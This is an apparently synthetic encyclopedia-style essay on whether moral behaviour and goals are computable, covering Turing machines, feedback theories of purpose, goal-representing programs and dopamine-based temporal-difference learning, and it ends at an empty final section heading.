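# Brains, programs and goals: whether moral behaviour is computable

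## What would it mean for moral behaviour to be computable?

Whether moral behaviour is computable is a question for ethics, the philosophy of mind and the theory of computation. People pursue goals and judge acts right or wrong. One old view holds that the brain does both by computing. If so, a sufficiently complex program could do the same. "Moral behaviour" here means what someone does in situations where right and wrong are at stake. A "moral judgement" is a verdict that an act, a person or an outcome is right or wrong, good or bad. People's behaviour can conflict with their judgements, as when someone tells a lie and disapproves of it.

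Colombo and Piccinini, in *The Computational Theory of Mind* (2023), find the view in Thomas Hobbes, who said in the seventeenth century that reasoning was adding and subtracting. René Descartes gave mechanical accounts of perception, memory and emotion but not of reasoning, because he believed that thought produces new behaviour that no fixed sequence of operations could. Neither had an exact notion of computing, and no one did until 1936.

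### Algorithms and Turing machines

An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output without further judgement. Logicians also use the term "effective method". *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives four conditions for such a method: the instructions are exact and finite in number, they lead to the result in a finite number of steps, a person could carry them out with pencil and paper, and the person needs no insight, intuition or ingenuity to do so. The last condition matters most for ethics. A procedure with the step "now do what a decent person would do" may be excellent advice, but it isn't an algorithm because that step requires judgement.

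The mathematician Alan Turing made the notion precise by describing an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, a finite number of internal states, and a table that determines what the machine does next. Suppose two people want to know whether they can split a pile of identical coins equally. They write one stroke on the tape for each coin, place the head on the first stroke, and start the machine in the state "Even".

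| State | Symbol under the head | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | stroke | move one square right | Odd |
| Odd | stroke | move one square right | Even |
| Even | blank | write Y | stop |
| Odd | blank | write N | stop |

With three coins, the machine goes from Even to Odd to Even to Odd, reaches the blank square and writes N. The same four lines work for a pile of any size. In mathematics, a function pairs each input with one output. This machine computes the function that pairs even numbers with Y and odd numbers with N. A function is computable if some algorithm gives the right output for every input in finite time. Turing also showed how to build a universal machine, which takes the table of any other machine as part of its input and imitates that machine. Ordinary computers are universal machines with limited memory.

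The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function that an algorithm can compute. Nobody has proved it, because the everyday idea of a mechanical procedure is not exact, and Turing described a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition". The main evidence is that logicians have defined the idea exactly in many very different ways, and all of these definitions give the same class of functions. Alonzo Church, for example, arrived at this class independently of Turing and by a different route.

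The thesis concerns only what a human being can work out by rote. It leaves open whether some other kind of machine could do more. For example, an imaginary machine that took half as long over each step as over the one before would finish infinitely many steps in twice the time it spent on the first, and could compute functions that no Turing machine can. The thesis also does not show that moral judgement is computable. It implies that a Turing machine can follow any procedure people use to tell right from wrong, but it does not apply if they rely on an insight that no procedure captures. Whether moral judgement is computable is a real question because some functions are uncomputable. The standard example is the halting problem, the task of telling for every program whether it will ever stop.

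### The mind as a computing system

The computational theory of mind is the view that thinking is a kind of computation carried out by the brain. Its defenders mean this literally, but they need not think that the brain resembles a laptop, or even that anyone could program it.

In the classical form of the theory, the mind stores symbols and transforms them by rules. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that the symbols make up a language of thought, in which simple parts combine into sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes how this would explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The same structure matters for moral judgement, which depends heavily on who did what to whom. A classical model of moral judgement would represent an act as a structured sentence, with places for the agent, the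 deed, the victim and the intention, and then apply rules to it.

The rival form uses neural networks. A network consists of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, each multiplied by the weight of its connection, and passes on a value that depends on the total. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. After training on people's verdicts, a network for moral judgement might take in a coded description of a case and output a number for how wrong the act was. Someone who inspected the weights might not find a rule against lying among them.

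Moral judgement could work like a neural network and still be computation. Engineers run neural networks on digital computers, and a network can implement a Turing-style machine. Multiplying and adding weights is as much an algorithm as long division is. So evidence that people do not consult explicit principles counts against the classical picture of moral judgement, but not against the broader computational theory. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, defending the classical picture, argued that a network either has parts that combine as symbols do, in which case it merely implements a classical system, or lacks such parts and cannot account for higher thought. Defenders of networks have disputed both claims.

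Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, calls the theory the main paradigm of its field and also one of the most contentious. One worry is that the theory is trivially true. If computing is defined loosely enough, a wall or a bucket of water also computes, and calling moral judgement a computation is uninformative. One reply is to reserve the word for systems whose parts have the function of manipulating some physical property by a step-by-step procedure. In the brain, that property might be the rate or timing of nerve impulses. Under this definition, the theory has the merit that it could turn out to be false.

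### Three levels: dividing a sum fairly

David Marr, who studied how the brain sees, argued in *Vision* (1982) that an information-processing device must be understood at three levels: what it computes and why, what representation and procedure it uses, and what hardware it runs on. His example is a supermarket cash register. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because people's conditions for a proper bill define addition. Buying nothing costs nothing, returning an item cancels its price, and the total stays the same if the goods are rung up in a different order or paid for in two piles.

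A moral example can be treated the same way, up to a point. Ann, Ben and Cal earn £90 for a job on which Ann worked two hours, Ben three and Cal four. Suppose fairness requires that they share out the whole sum, that equal hours earn equal pay, and that someone who works several hours gets the same total as that many people working one hour each. We can then replace the three workers with nine one-hour workers, who must get £10 each. So Ann gets £20, Ben £30 and Cal £40, and no other division meets all the conditions.

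How the three compute their shares is a separate question from what they compute. They could add up the hours, divide 90 by 9 and multiply by each person's hours. Or they could deal out pound coins in rounds, two to Ann, three to Ben and four to Cal, until the coins run out after ten rounds. Both procedures give the same shares, but they have different results if interrupted. After five rounds of dealing, everyone has half of what they are due, whereas after the first multiplication, Ann has £20 and the others have nothing. Marr thought such differences were valuable evidence, and reports that experiments on perception showed that the brain does not use one early algorithm for stereo vision. The hardware is a third question, since a telephone or a child with a heap of coins can carry out the same procedure.

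The comparison with the cash register is weaker at the top level, because people disagree about fair shares in a way that shoppers don't disagree about bills. Someone who thinks that need should count, or that friends should split evenly, will reject the condition about hours and end up with a different function. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, stress that the top level includes a "why" question, and that its answer lies outside the device. They describe a network in the brainstem that turns signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position by integration, the mathematical operation that sums up change over time. Integration is the right operation because the eye's position is related to its velocity in that way. This fact about eyes settles which function fits the task, and moral philosophers argue a good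 deal about whether any fact does the same for fairness.

### Four claims

The sentence "morality is computable" can express several different claims, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from sliding between them.

1. Moral behaviour can be simulated: some program would do what a person does in morally significant situations.
2. Human moral judgement is a computation: the brain reaches its verdicts by running some algorithm.
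3. An algorithm can decide moral truth: it would return the correct answer to every moral question.
4. Running the right program would make something a moral agent, that is, a being whose acts can be right or wrong and whom others can hold to account for them.

If the brain's moral judgement is a computation of Turing's kind, it is fairly safe to infer that some program could reproduce its judgements, given enough time and memory. Reproducing moral behaviour would take more, since people do not always act as they judge. But a program that reproduced the judgements would not show that the brain computes them. Colombo and Piccinini point out that a Turing machine's ability to mimic reasoning does not entail that human beings reason mechanically. Similarly, a forecaster's program can track a storm even though the atmosphere is not running a program.

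A brain could compute all its moral verdicts and still get many of them wrong, so a computing brain does not guarantee an algorithm for moral truth. Similarly, mathematicians' brains might work by computation even though no mechanical procedure can sort every mathematical statement into those that a given formal system can prove, those it can disprove and those it leaves open. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) recounts this result, which Church and Turing proved. Moral truth might also be easy to compute even if human judgement is not a computation. On the view that nothing is ever really wrong, for example, a one-line program that prints "no" correctly answers every question of the form "Is this act wrong?"

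The claim about agency depends on the difference between simulating a process, which reproduces its behaviour or structure, and realising it, which produces a genuine instance. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but a program that simulates addition really does add. The question is whether moral agency is more like the storm or more like addition. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a program that converses without understanding, is the best-known argument that thought in general is like the storm. Aaronson, a computer scientist, complains that critics of thinking machines tend to confuse this question with one about what programs can do. They declare a thinking machine impossible in principle, then support this with a list of things no program will ever manage in practice. A program that did everything on the list would refute the practical claim but would not settle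 whether a machine can think. Moral agency also does not require an algorithm for moral truth, since people count as moral agents and nobody has such an algorithm.

### Why computability is cheap

Suppose only three yes-or-no facts about an act matter: whether it harms someone, whether that person agreed to it, and whether it breaks a promise. If a table marks each of the eight possible situations "allowed" or "forbidden", a program can look up the verdict on any of them. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to fill in the table, and all of them are computable, including the one that allows everything and the one that forbids only harmless acts that break no promise. So we can't judge whether a set of verdicts is any good from the fact that it is computable.

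Aaronson applies the same reasoning to human conversation. People judge one another to be conscious after a short exchange, so some finite amount of information is enough; Aaronson allows a generous 10²⁰ bits. A finite table could list every possible history of such an exchange and what a particular person would do next in each case, so the function from histories to responses is computable. The table would include that person's responses to any exchanges about betrayals and broken promises. Anyone who thinks that no program could pass for a human being, in moral matters or any others, needs an argument from outside computability theory, which can rule out a program only when the possible questions have no upper limit.

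The physicist Roger Penrose, who has argued that human mathematical understanding is not computable, saw this difficulty. He replied that a computer filled with lists might give the right answers by luck, but that this would not explain how anyone decides which answers are right. Aaronson finds the reply unsatisfying because Penrose gives up the hope of a test that people can pass and computers cannot, and falls back on what goes on inside the machine. The reply is a weak defence of Penrose's original claim, but it is stronger as a remark about ethics, because the look-up argument proves that a suitable table exists among all the possible ones without showing how to pick it out.

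A further problem is that no finite list of agreed verdicts determines by itself how to decide new cases. Suppose a table records fair divisions of £90 among three people who all worked three hours, and gives each of them £30. The rules "split equally" and "pay by the hour" both fit that table, but they give different answers for Ann, Ben and Cal, who worked two, three and four hours. A program that goes beyond its list must therefore contain some principle for extending it, whether a programmer wrote that principle or training produced it.

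The table would also be far too large to build. With a row for every string of a thousand letters and spaces, about the length of a short newspaper item, it would have some 10¹⁴³¹ rows. Aaronson cites an upper bound of roughly 10¹²² bits for any process that anyone could observe. Faster machines would not help, because each extra letter multiplies the number of rows by 27. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence that every program able to pass for human must be this wasteful, as a critic might still conjecture, and he sees little hope of proving it. Language models now converse at length without any such table, which makes the conjecture even harder to believe.

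That leaves the question of whether the verdict is all that matters. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) treats a huge look-up table as a way of using more memory to gain speed, and finds it irrelevant to the philosophy of mind. Some of Searle's critics grant that a giant table would understand nothing, but argue that a compact program with the same outputs would need concepts and a capacity to learn and reason, which one expects to find in a mind. Aaronson finds the idea extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. A similar worry arises in ethics when two people hand in a lost wallet, one out of concern for the owner and the other because a camera is recording. A table of situations and acts has the same entry for both, but most people would not think equally well of them.

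## Can a machine have a goal in the sense in which a person has one?

The two people who hand in the lost wallet do the same thing with different goals. Two programs could differ in this way only if programs can have goals. Broadly, a goal is an outcome, either represented in a system or built into it, that the system adjusts its behaviour to reach. This definition covers even a heating system, and the dispute is about whether it leaves out something that people have.

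### Purpose as feedback

The modern debate grew out of anti-aircraft gunnery. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the present state and an intended one.

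The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, with Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, set out a general theory of purpose in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. They started from voluntary action. Someone who lifts a glass of water chooses to bring it to the mouth but does not choose which muscles contract. They denied that every machine is purposeful. A clock is made for a purpose, but its hands do not move towards any final condition, and a gun works just as well when someone fires it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because its own machinery corrects its course.

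It does so by negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the next movement and the movement reduces the error. Take a torpedo that steers by a ship's noise, and suppose that the ship lies 40 degrees to the right of its heading. Once a second, the torpedo's machinery goes through the same cycle:

1. Microphones measure the angle between the heading and the noise.
2. The rudder turns the torpedo towards the noise by that angle multiplied by a fixed number, *k*.
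3. The microphones measure again.

If the error before a turn is *e*, the error after it is *e* − *ke*, or (1 − *k*)*e*. With *k* = 0.5 the errors run 40, 20, 10, 5, approaching zero. If the ship swerves, the next measurement includes the swerve and the rudder corrects for it. With *k* = 2.5 the errors run 40, −60, 90, −135, where a minus sign means the ship is now on the left. Each turn overshoots by more than the last, and the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same failure in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back. These patients show no obvious trouble with movement at rest, but when they try to drink from a glass, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The three suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls this kind of feedback. The comparison is persuasive because the machine and the patient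 fail in the same way, which no one would expect from a loose analogy.

Feedback also solved an old problem with explaining an act by its goal, which had seemed to make the future cause the present. *The Engineering of Purpose* illustrates the solution with the tank of a flush toilet. When the water falls, a float sinks and opens a valve. The incoming water then lifts the float, which closes the valve. The causes form a loop, but each one comes before its effect.

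The theory fits some cases badly. A frog strikes at a fly so fast that no signal from the fly could alter the strike once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed such acts as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback. They ranked behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, and someone who throws a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both the stone and the target. They thought people may differ from other mammals partly in how many such predictions they can combine. On this view, a person's purposes differ from a torpedo's largely in degree.

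### Whose purpose is it?

The philosopher Richard Taylor rejected nearly all of this. The 1943 paper had defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that, by that definition, a motionless object among moving ones would be "behaving". His more serious objection was that nobody can identify the goal of a machine's movements without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo that hits a ship also destroys itself. One might say that we call the hit its goal because the navy wanted a hit. Taylor held that purpose requires a desire for something in the future and a belief, perhaps tacit, that the behaviour will bring it about.

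Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, with the example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a driver or a set of sensors and controls was steering. The man has the same reason to jump aside in either case. But Taylor could accept that and still say that only the driver wants him dead. An engineer who wanted to kill the man could build a car that moved exactly as it would with a murderous driver.

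A better answer to Taylor's worry about picking out the goal is to change the circumstances and see what the behaviour holds steady. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) discusses plankton that rise and sink during the day. Experiments with lamps can show that the plankton keep the light around them roughly constant, though evolution probably favoured the habit because it keeps them away from predators. So what a behaviour is directed at can differ from its function. The same is true of machines. If a homing torpedo turns round and heads for the noise of the ship that fired it, it is steering towards something that neither its makers nor the ship's crew want to hit, so what it steers towards is a fact about the torpedo that their wishes don't determine.

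Hans Jonas, a philosopher of biology, raised a different objection in *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953). If a human pilot steers the torpedo, the purpose is the pilot's and the torpedo is only an instrument. Jonas saw no reason why replacing the pilot with a regulator that steers in the same way should give that purpose to the regulator, or to the torpedo as a whole. An animal has to keep taking in food or die, so things matter to it and it acts because of what it needs, whereas nothing matters to a torpedo. Jonas concluded that feedback might be necessary for purpose but could not be sufficient.

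If Jonas's point were only that the purpose came from someone else, it would rule out many human goals too. A soldier gets an objective from an officer, and a nurse may have taken up nursing because her parents insisted, but the goals are still their own. Jonas's point about need is harder to answer. The philosophers of biology Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio have tried to explain need in causal terms. A cell makes a membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that make it, so the cell's activity maintains the conditions of its own existence. If they are right, Jonas was wrong to think that science could not account for need, but he was right about the torpedo. A machine that had to find its own fuel and rebuild its own parts would have needs in this sense. An ordinary program would not, since somebody else repairs the computer and supplies its electricity. It is less clear that goals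 require needs, since people try to finish crosswords, which does nothing to keep them alive, and some have starved themselves for a cause.

### Goals stored in a program

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observes that the critics mostly accepted the idea of feedback but objected to treating the purposeful system as a black box, defining its purpose from the outside without asking how it works. One of these critics, Israel Scheffler, described a cat crouching at an empty mousehole, waiting for a mouse. No mouse is there to send the cat signals, so feedback from the goal cannot explain what it is waiting for. People are in the same position whenever they work for something that does not exist yet, such as a cure or a fairer tax. The obvious remedy is to say that the goal is represented inside the system.

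The General Problem Solver, a program Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1957, stored one description of the present situation and another of the situation it had to reach. It used means–ends analysis, finding a difference between the two descriptions and picking an action that reduced it. If something prevented the action, removing the obstacle became a new goal. Newell and Simon's everyday illustration was a parent who has to take a child to nursery school in a car that won't start. A simplified version of this problem needs three actions.

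| Action | What it changes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to school | where the child is | a working battery |
| Fit a new battery | whether the battery works | a mechanic at the house |
| Telephone the repair shop | whether a mechanic is at the house | a telephone |

At the start the child is at home, the battery is flat, no mechanic is at the house, and there is a telephone.

1. The child is at home and should be at school. Driving would change that, but it requires a working battery. New goal: a working battery.
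2. The battery is flat and should work. Fitting a new one would change that, but it requires a mechanic. New goal: a mechanic at the house.
3. No mechanic is there. Telephoning would bring one, and nothing prevents it, so this is the first thing to do.
4. Once the mechanic has come, fitting the battery becomes possible, and after that so does driving.

The program works backwards from the goal to choose its actions, then carries them out in order to reach it. It can also pursue the same goal by different means. If the list included a lift from a neighbour, the program could get the child to school without fixing the flat battery. Scheffler's difficulty does not arise, because "child at school" describes a situation that need not exist when the program starts, or ever.

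Means–ends analysis has trouble with problems that require a step away from the goal, such as river-crossing puzzles in which someone has to row the boat back. Newell and Simon still thought that people often use it. They compared the program's steps with the remarks of a student who thought aloud while solving the same logic problems, and many, but not all, of the steps matched. This is evidence only about how people pursue a goal once they have it, since the experimenters gave the student the goal, just as the programmers gave it to the program.

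The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that researchers in his field fooled themselves with names. If a programmer labels part of a program "goal", readers will credit the program with a goal, so McDermott recommended trying a meaningless label to see whether the impression survives. Much of it survives in this case, because replacing "child at school" with "child at the doctor's" leads the program, given suitable actions, to produce a different plan that fits the new description. Under any label, the stored description does part of what a person's goal does.

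### Goals as a way of predicting

From 1971 onwards, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that does not depend on finding a goal inside the machine. One could predict a chess computer's next move by calculating what the electricity in its circuits will do or by studying its program. It is usually much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and to work out which move would be best. Dennett called this method the intentional stance. In his view, to have goals and beliefs is to behave in ways that this method predicts reliably and in detail, for people as much as for computers.

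This test is stricter than it sounds. It excludes Dennett's own example, a lectern, because saying that the lectern wants to stay where it is predicts nothing we did not already know. A marble in a bowl is harder for other theories to exclude. Okasha explains that the philosopher Ernest Nagel took goal-directed systems to be those that can reach the goal from different starting points and make up for disturbances. A marble rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side, and rolls back if someone pushes it, so Nagel needed a further condition to exclude it, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Dennett can say that gravity predicts the marble's motion just as easily and that a goal would add nothing.

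*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* imagines a robot programmed to find anything that looks blue and shoot it with a laser. Observers may think the robot's goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world. The essay argues that the robot isn't minimising anything because it only follows its program, and that the goal is the observers' interpretation. The conclusion seems right, but not for that reason. The General Problem Solver also only followed its program, and so do people if the computational theory of mind is true. Dennett's test gives a better reason. If the robot really had the goal of removing blue, we would expect it to try something else, such as paint, when the laser failed, but it just keeps firing.

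If goals are whatever makes prediction easy, they may seem to exist only in the mind of the person predicting. Okasha raises this possibility about goals in biology, where Nagel and others had assumed that goal-directedness is an objective property. Dennett answered that such predictions rely on real patterns in behaviour. Someone who could calculate the path of every particle in a stockbroker's office might predict the exact movements with which the broker places an order, but would miss that the broker could have placed the same order by telephone or by letter. But Dennett's test cannot distinguish two systems that behave alike. The giant look-up table would be as predictable as the person it copies, so by this test it would have the same goals. Anyone who finds that absurd must think, with Taylor and Jonas, that whether a system has goals also depends on what is inside it.

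### Goals written as programs

People have ordinary goals, such as getting a child to school, but they also invent much stranger ones. Gareth Wild, for example, set out to park in every space in one supermarket's car park. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) retells his case and proposes that we can represent such a goal as a program. The program takes a record of what someone did and outputs a reward, a number for how well that behaviour met the goal.

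To collect goals, the researchers built a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture. They asked people to explore it and invent a game for one player, with a scoring system, that used only what was in the room. This gave them 98 usable games, which they translated by hand from English into a formal language. One participant's game involved throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. In readable form, and assuming one point for each success, the goal looks like this:

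```
A throw succeeds if these things happen in order:
    1. the player is on the rug, holding a block
    2. the player lets go, and the block is moving
    3. the block comes to rest on the desk
and, from start to finish:
    - the player stays on the rug
    - nothing on the desk breaks

Score = number of successful throws
```

Suppose the player's first block lands on the desk but smashes a lamp, the second lands safely, and the player throws the third after stepping off the rug. The program checks each condition against the record and returns a score of 1. A thermostat's target, by comparison, is a single temperature, however the room reaches it. Many moral aims restrict the means as well as the end, as when someone wants to pay for a child's operation without stealing the money. A program can represent an aim of this form, provided somebody has defined stealing as precisely as the researchers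 defined "on" and "holding".

The games had many parts in common. The researchers counted 126 different building blocks, such as "at some point the player holds an object". The five most common accounted for almost half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once. People also relied on common sense about objects, so their games involved throwing balls and stacking blocks but never stacking balls.

Davidson and colleagues then wrote a program to invent new games. It learned to score a game on 89 features, such as its length and whether its components were connected, so that the 98 human games scored higher than some 100,000 copies that the researchers had spoiled by replacing a random part. A search procedure modelled on evolution then altered and recombined games, keeping the best one in each of 2,000 categories. The human games fell into only 47 of these categories. Next, 100 people rated games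 without knowing where they came from: 30 human games, 30 generated games from the same categories, and 30 generated games from categories with no human games.

Raters' scores for human games and generated games from the same categories did not differ significantly on any of seven questions, including how fun, creative and human-like the games were. Raters found generated games far from the human examples harder to understand, less fun to play or watch, and less human-like. The gap in human-likeness between these games and the human ones was 1.40 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, compared with 0.20 for generated games close to human examples. Some of the distant games were pointless as a whole because they combined sensible parts, such as ball-throwing and block-stacking, that had little to do with each other.

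The lack of a detected difference between the human games and the generated games near them is weaker evidence than it looks. The raters did not agree much, and they read descriptions that the language model GPT-4 had written for both kinds of game, which may have hidden some oddities. The researchers also left the ten lowest-scoring distant games out of the analysis, so quality may drop more with distance from the human examples than the ratings show.

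The study is limited as evidence about human goals in general. The goals were playful, and the instructions required a score. The researchers left out six games as unclear and two as too complex, and they acknowledge that their translation by hand may have been arbitrary in places. They also say it isn't obvious how to write a goal such as doing well in school as a program. They did show that a program can state a wide range of goals that people make up, including goals with conditions on how to reach them. Whether the brain stores goals in this form, or learns from a reward signal that the chemical dopamine carries, is a separate question. The generator never tried to play any of its games, and it produced descriptions of goals without adopting them.

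### Replacing a final goal

A final goal is one that someone pursues for its own sake. The General Problem Solver could set up and drop subgoals, but it had no way to ask whether the child ought to go to school. People seem able to question any of their goals in this way. Wild, for example, could have decided halfway round the car park that the whole project was silly.

The theory of computation allows a program to replace its goals. A program can store its goal as data and overwrite it, and researchers are already working on agents that propose and pursue their own goals. Davidson and colleagues suggest that future programs might choose among new goals by how novel they are or how much the program would learn from them. A critic can reply that novelty or learning is then the program's real final goal, which its designers chose and the program never assesses.

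This criticism applies equally to people. Suppose a man gives up trying to get rich because the effort is making him miserable. He has judged wealth by whether it makes him happy, so wealth was not his final goal. If he had given it up for no reason, his goal would merely have changed, and a program with a random number generator can change its goal in the same way. David Hume held that reason finds the means to our ends but cannot set the ends themselves. If he was right, a person's final goals are given just as a program's are, though a person's come from nature and upbringing.

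Kant and his followers disagree with Hume and hold that reason can reject an aim on its own authority, for instance because not everyone could act on it. The philosopher Henry Richardson has argued that people can revise their final ends by fitting them together, without appealing to a single overriding end. A woman may value honesty and loyalty each for its own sake, and change her idea of what loyalty demands after a friend asks her to lie in court. Neither value is a means to the other, and she need not appeal to a third. Richardson's account is closer to how people change their minds about what matters, and the argument about the man and his money does not apply to it. But a program can also weigh many aims against one another and alter the ones that fit worst. To show that the woman does something no program could do, a critic would have to show either that her judgement of what fits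 cannot be made exact, or that she changes her mind because she sees that the lie would be wrong and that seeing this takes more than having goals.

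## Does the brain pursue goals by running an algorithm?

A program can pursue a goal, at least in the sense that a stored description guides what it does, but this does not show that people pursue goals by computing. The case researchers understand best is learning from reward, in which an animal learns, for example, to expect juice after a tone and to repeat whatever brought the juice. Computer scientists devised an algorithm for this kind of learning, and neuroscientists found brain cells whose activity closely resembles one of the quantities the algorithm computes.

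### Learning from errors in prediction

The algorithm is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed. It treats the world as a series of states, such as "waiting" or "hearing the tone". Each state *s* has a value, *V*(*s*), which is the learner's estimate of the total reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. When the learner moves from *s* to the next state, *s*′, and collects a reward *r* (which may be zero), it calculates an error:

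δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward one step further away is worth γ times as much. *V*(*s*) is what the learner expected, and *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) is what it got plus what it now expects, so a positive error δ means things have gone better than expected. The learner then adds αδ to *V*(*s*), where the learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate.

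Suppose a tone sounds at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 follows one step later. Let γ be 0.8 and α be 0.5, and let all values start at 0. Assume that the value of waiting for the tone stays at 0 and that nothing of value comes after the juice. The error is then 0.8 × *V*(tone) when the tone sounds, and 1 − *V*(tone) when the juice arrives. On the fifth trial, the juice does not come.

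| Trial | *V*(tone) before | Error at the tone | Error when juice is due | *V*(tone) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.7 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |
| 5 (no juice) | 0.9375 | 0.75 | −0.9375 | 0.46875 |

Over the first four trials, the error when the juice arrives shrinks, while the error when the tone sounds grows. When the juice doesn't come, the error is negative at the moment the juice was due.

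The algorithm can also learn when the reward is fully expected. Suppose *V*(tone) has reached 1 after long training, and a light then comes on one step before the tone. The first time this happens, the tone's arrival produces an error of 0.8 × 1 − 0 = 0.8, so the value of the light rises to 0.4, even though the juice came as expected. The learner can therefore work back from a reward to its earliest signs without remembering the whole sequence.

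### The dopamine recordings

Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release in other parts of the brain. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, proposed that the activity of these neurons in monkeys signals errors in predicting reward. The neurons responded to sips of juice or pieces of apple that came at random times. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* recounts that when a tone or light regularly came before the food, the response to the food decreased and the response to the tone or light increased. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* adds that the neurons fired less when a reward was worse than predicted. If a reward came late, their activity dropped at the usual time and rose when the reward arrived.

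This matches the pattern in the table, but the resemblance does not show that the animal learns from the signal. Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, tested this by making dopamine neurons in mice sensitive to light. The natural burst lasts about 200 milliseconds, and they found that a brief artificial burst was enough to reinforce an action.

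The equation does not specify what the states are, and an animal often cannot tell which state it is in. One solution is a "belief state", in which the learner gives each possible state a probability and averages the states' values, weighted by those probabilities. Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018), in *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, trained mice in a small-reward situation and a large-reward situation, then occasionally gave them intermediate rewards. The dopamine response did not simply rise with the size of the reward. That makes sense if a lower intermediate reward leads the mouse to think it is in the small-reward situation, where the reward is better than expected, while a higher one suggests the large-reward situation, where it is worse than expected.

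In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test of the idea. They taught 30 mice that water followed a certain odour 75 per cent of the time. Some mice then also received water without warning between trials, while others received the same extra water but always after a new odour. A standard measure of how informative the first odour was, the chance of water with it minus the chance without it, fell from 0.75 to 0.25 in both groups. Yet only the mice that got unannounced water licked less in anticipation after the first odour. Their dopamine response to it also fell more than in the other group.

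The equation can explain this if waiting has a value. If free juice makes waiting worth 0.3, a fully learned tone produces an error of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 instead of 0.8. If a signal always comes before the free juice, that juice is one step further away, so waiting is worth only 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the error at the tone is 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56.

The explanation depends on choosing the right states. Qian and colleagues found that a version with no states between trials predicted no change, and one with perfect timing predicted a drop in both groups. The best version divided the mouse's belief between "the next trial is some way off" and "it could start at any moment". They also trained neural networks that received only the odours and the water as input. These networks developed similar internal states without anyone specifying them, which is some evidence that the states were not just chosen to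 fit the data.

### From an equation to a circuit

If the brain calculates δ, the subtraction must happen somewhere, but natural rewards affect so many regions at once that it is hard to tell where. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, therefore replaced the reward with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward learning. One odour came before this stimulation on 75 per cent of trials. Over many sessions, the mice developed a dopamine response to the odour and a dip when the expected stimulation did not come. Both effects were small, about 5 per cent of the response to unexpected water.

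A second experiment is better evidence. In mice with no training on the task, the researchers stimulated a type of accumbens neuron, the D1 neuron, whose activity behaves like a value. They used seven patterns, including steady pulses and ramps up and down. Dopamine rose when the stimulation started and dropped when it stopped, as expected if the circuit responds to changes in value. During long steady stimulation, dopamine settled below its resting level. This fits the temporal-difference error, which is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 with a constant value of 1, no reward and γ = 0.8, whereas a pure measure of change would have returned to zero.

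Campbell and colleagues also returned to natural rewards and silenced the accumbens with a drug. The dopamine response to predicted water rose sharply while the response to unpredicted water did not change, as would happen if the drug removed *V*(*s*) from the subtraction. In Mesa's *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (2026), the psychologist Kauê Costa notes that the work has yet to show that stimulating the circuit changes an animal's choices. Naoshige Uchida, one of the researchers, does not claim that all reward learning depends on temporal-difference learning, or even on dopamine.

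### Habits and plans

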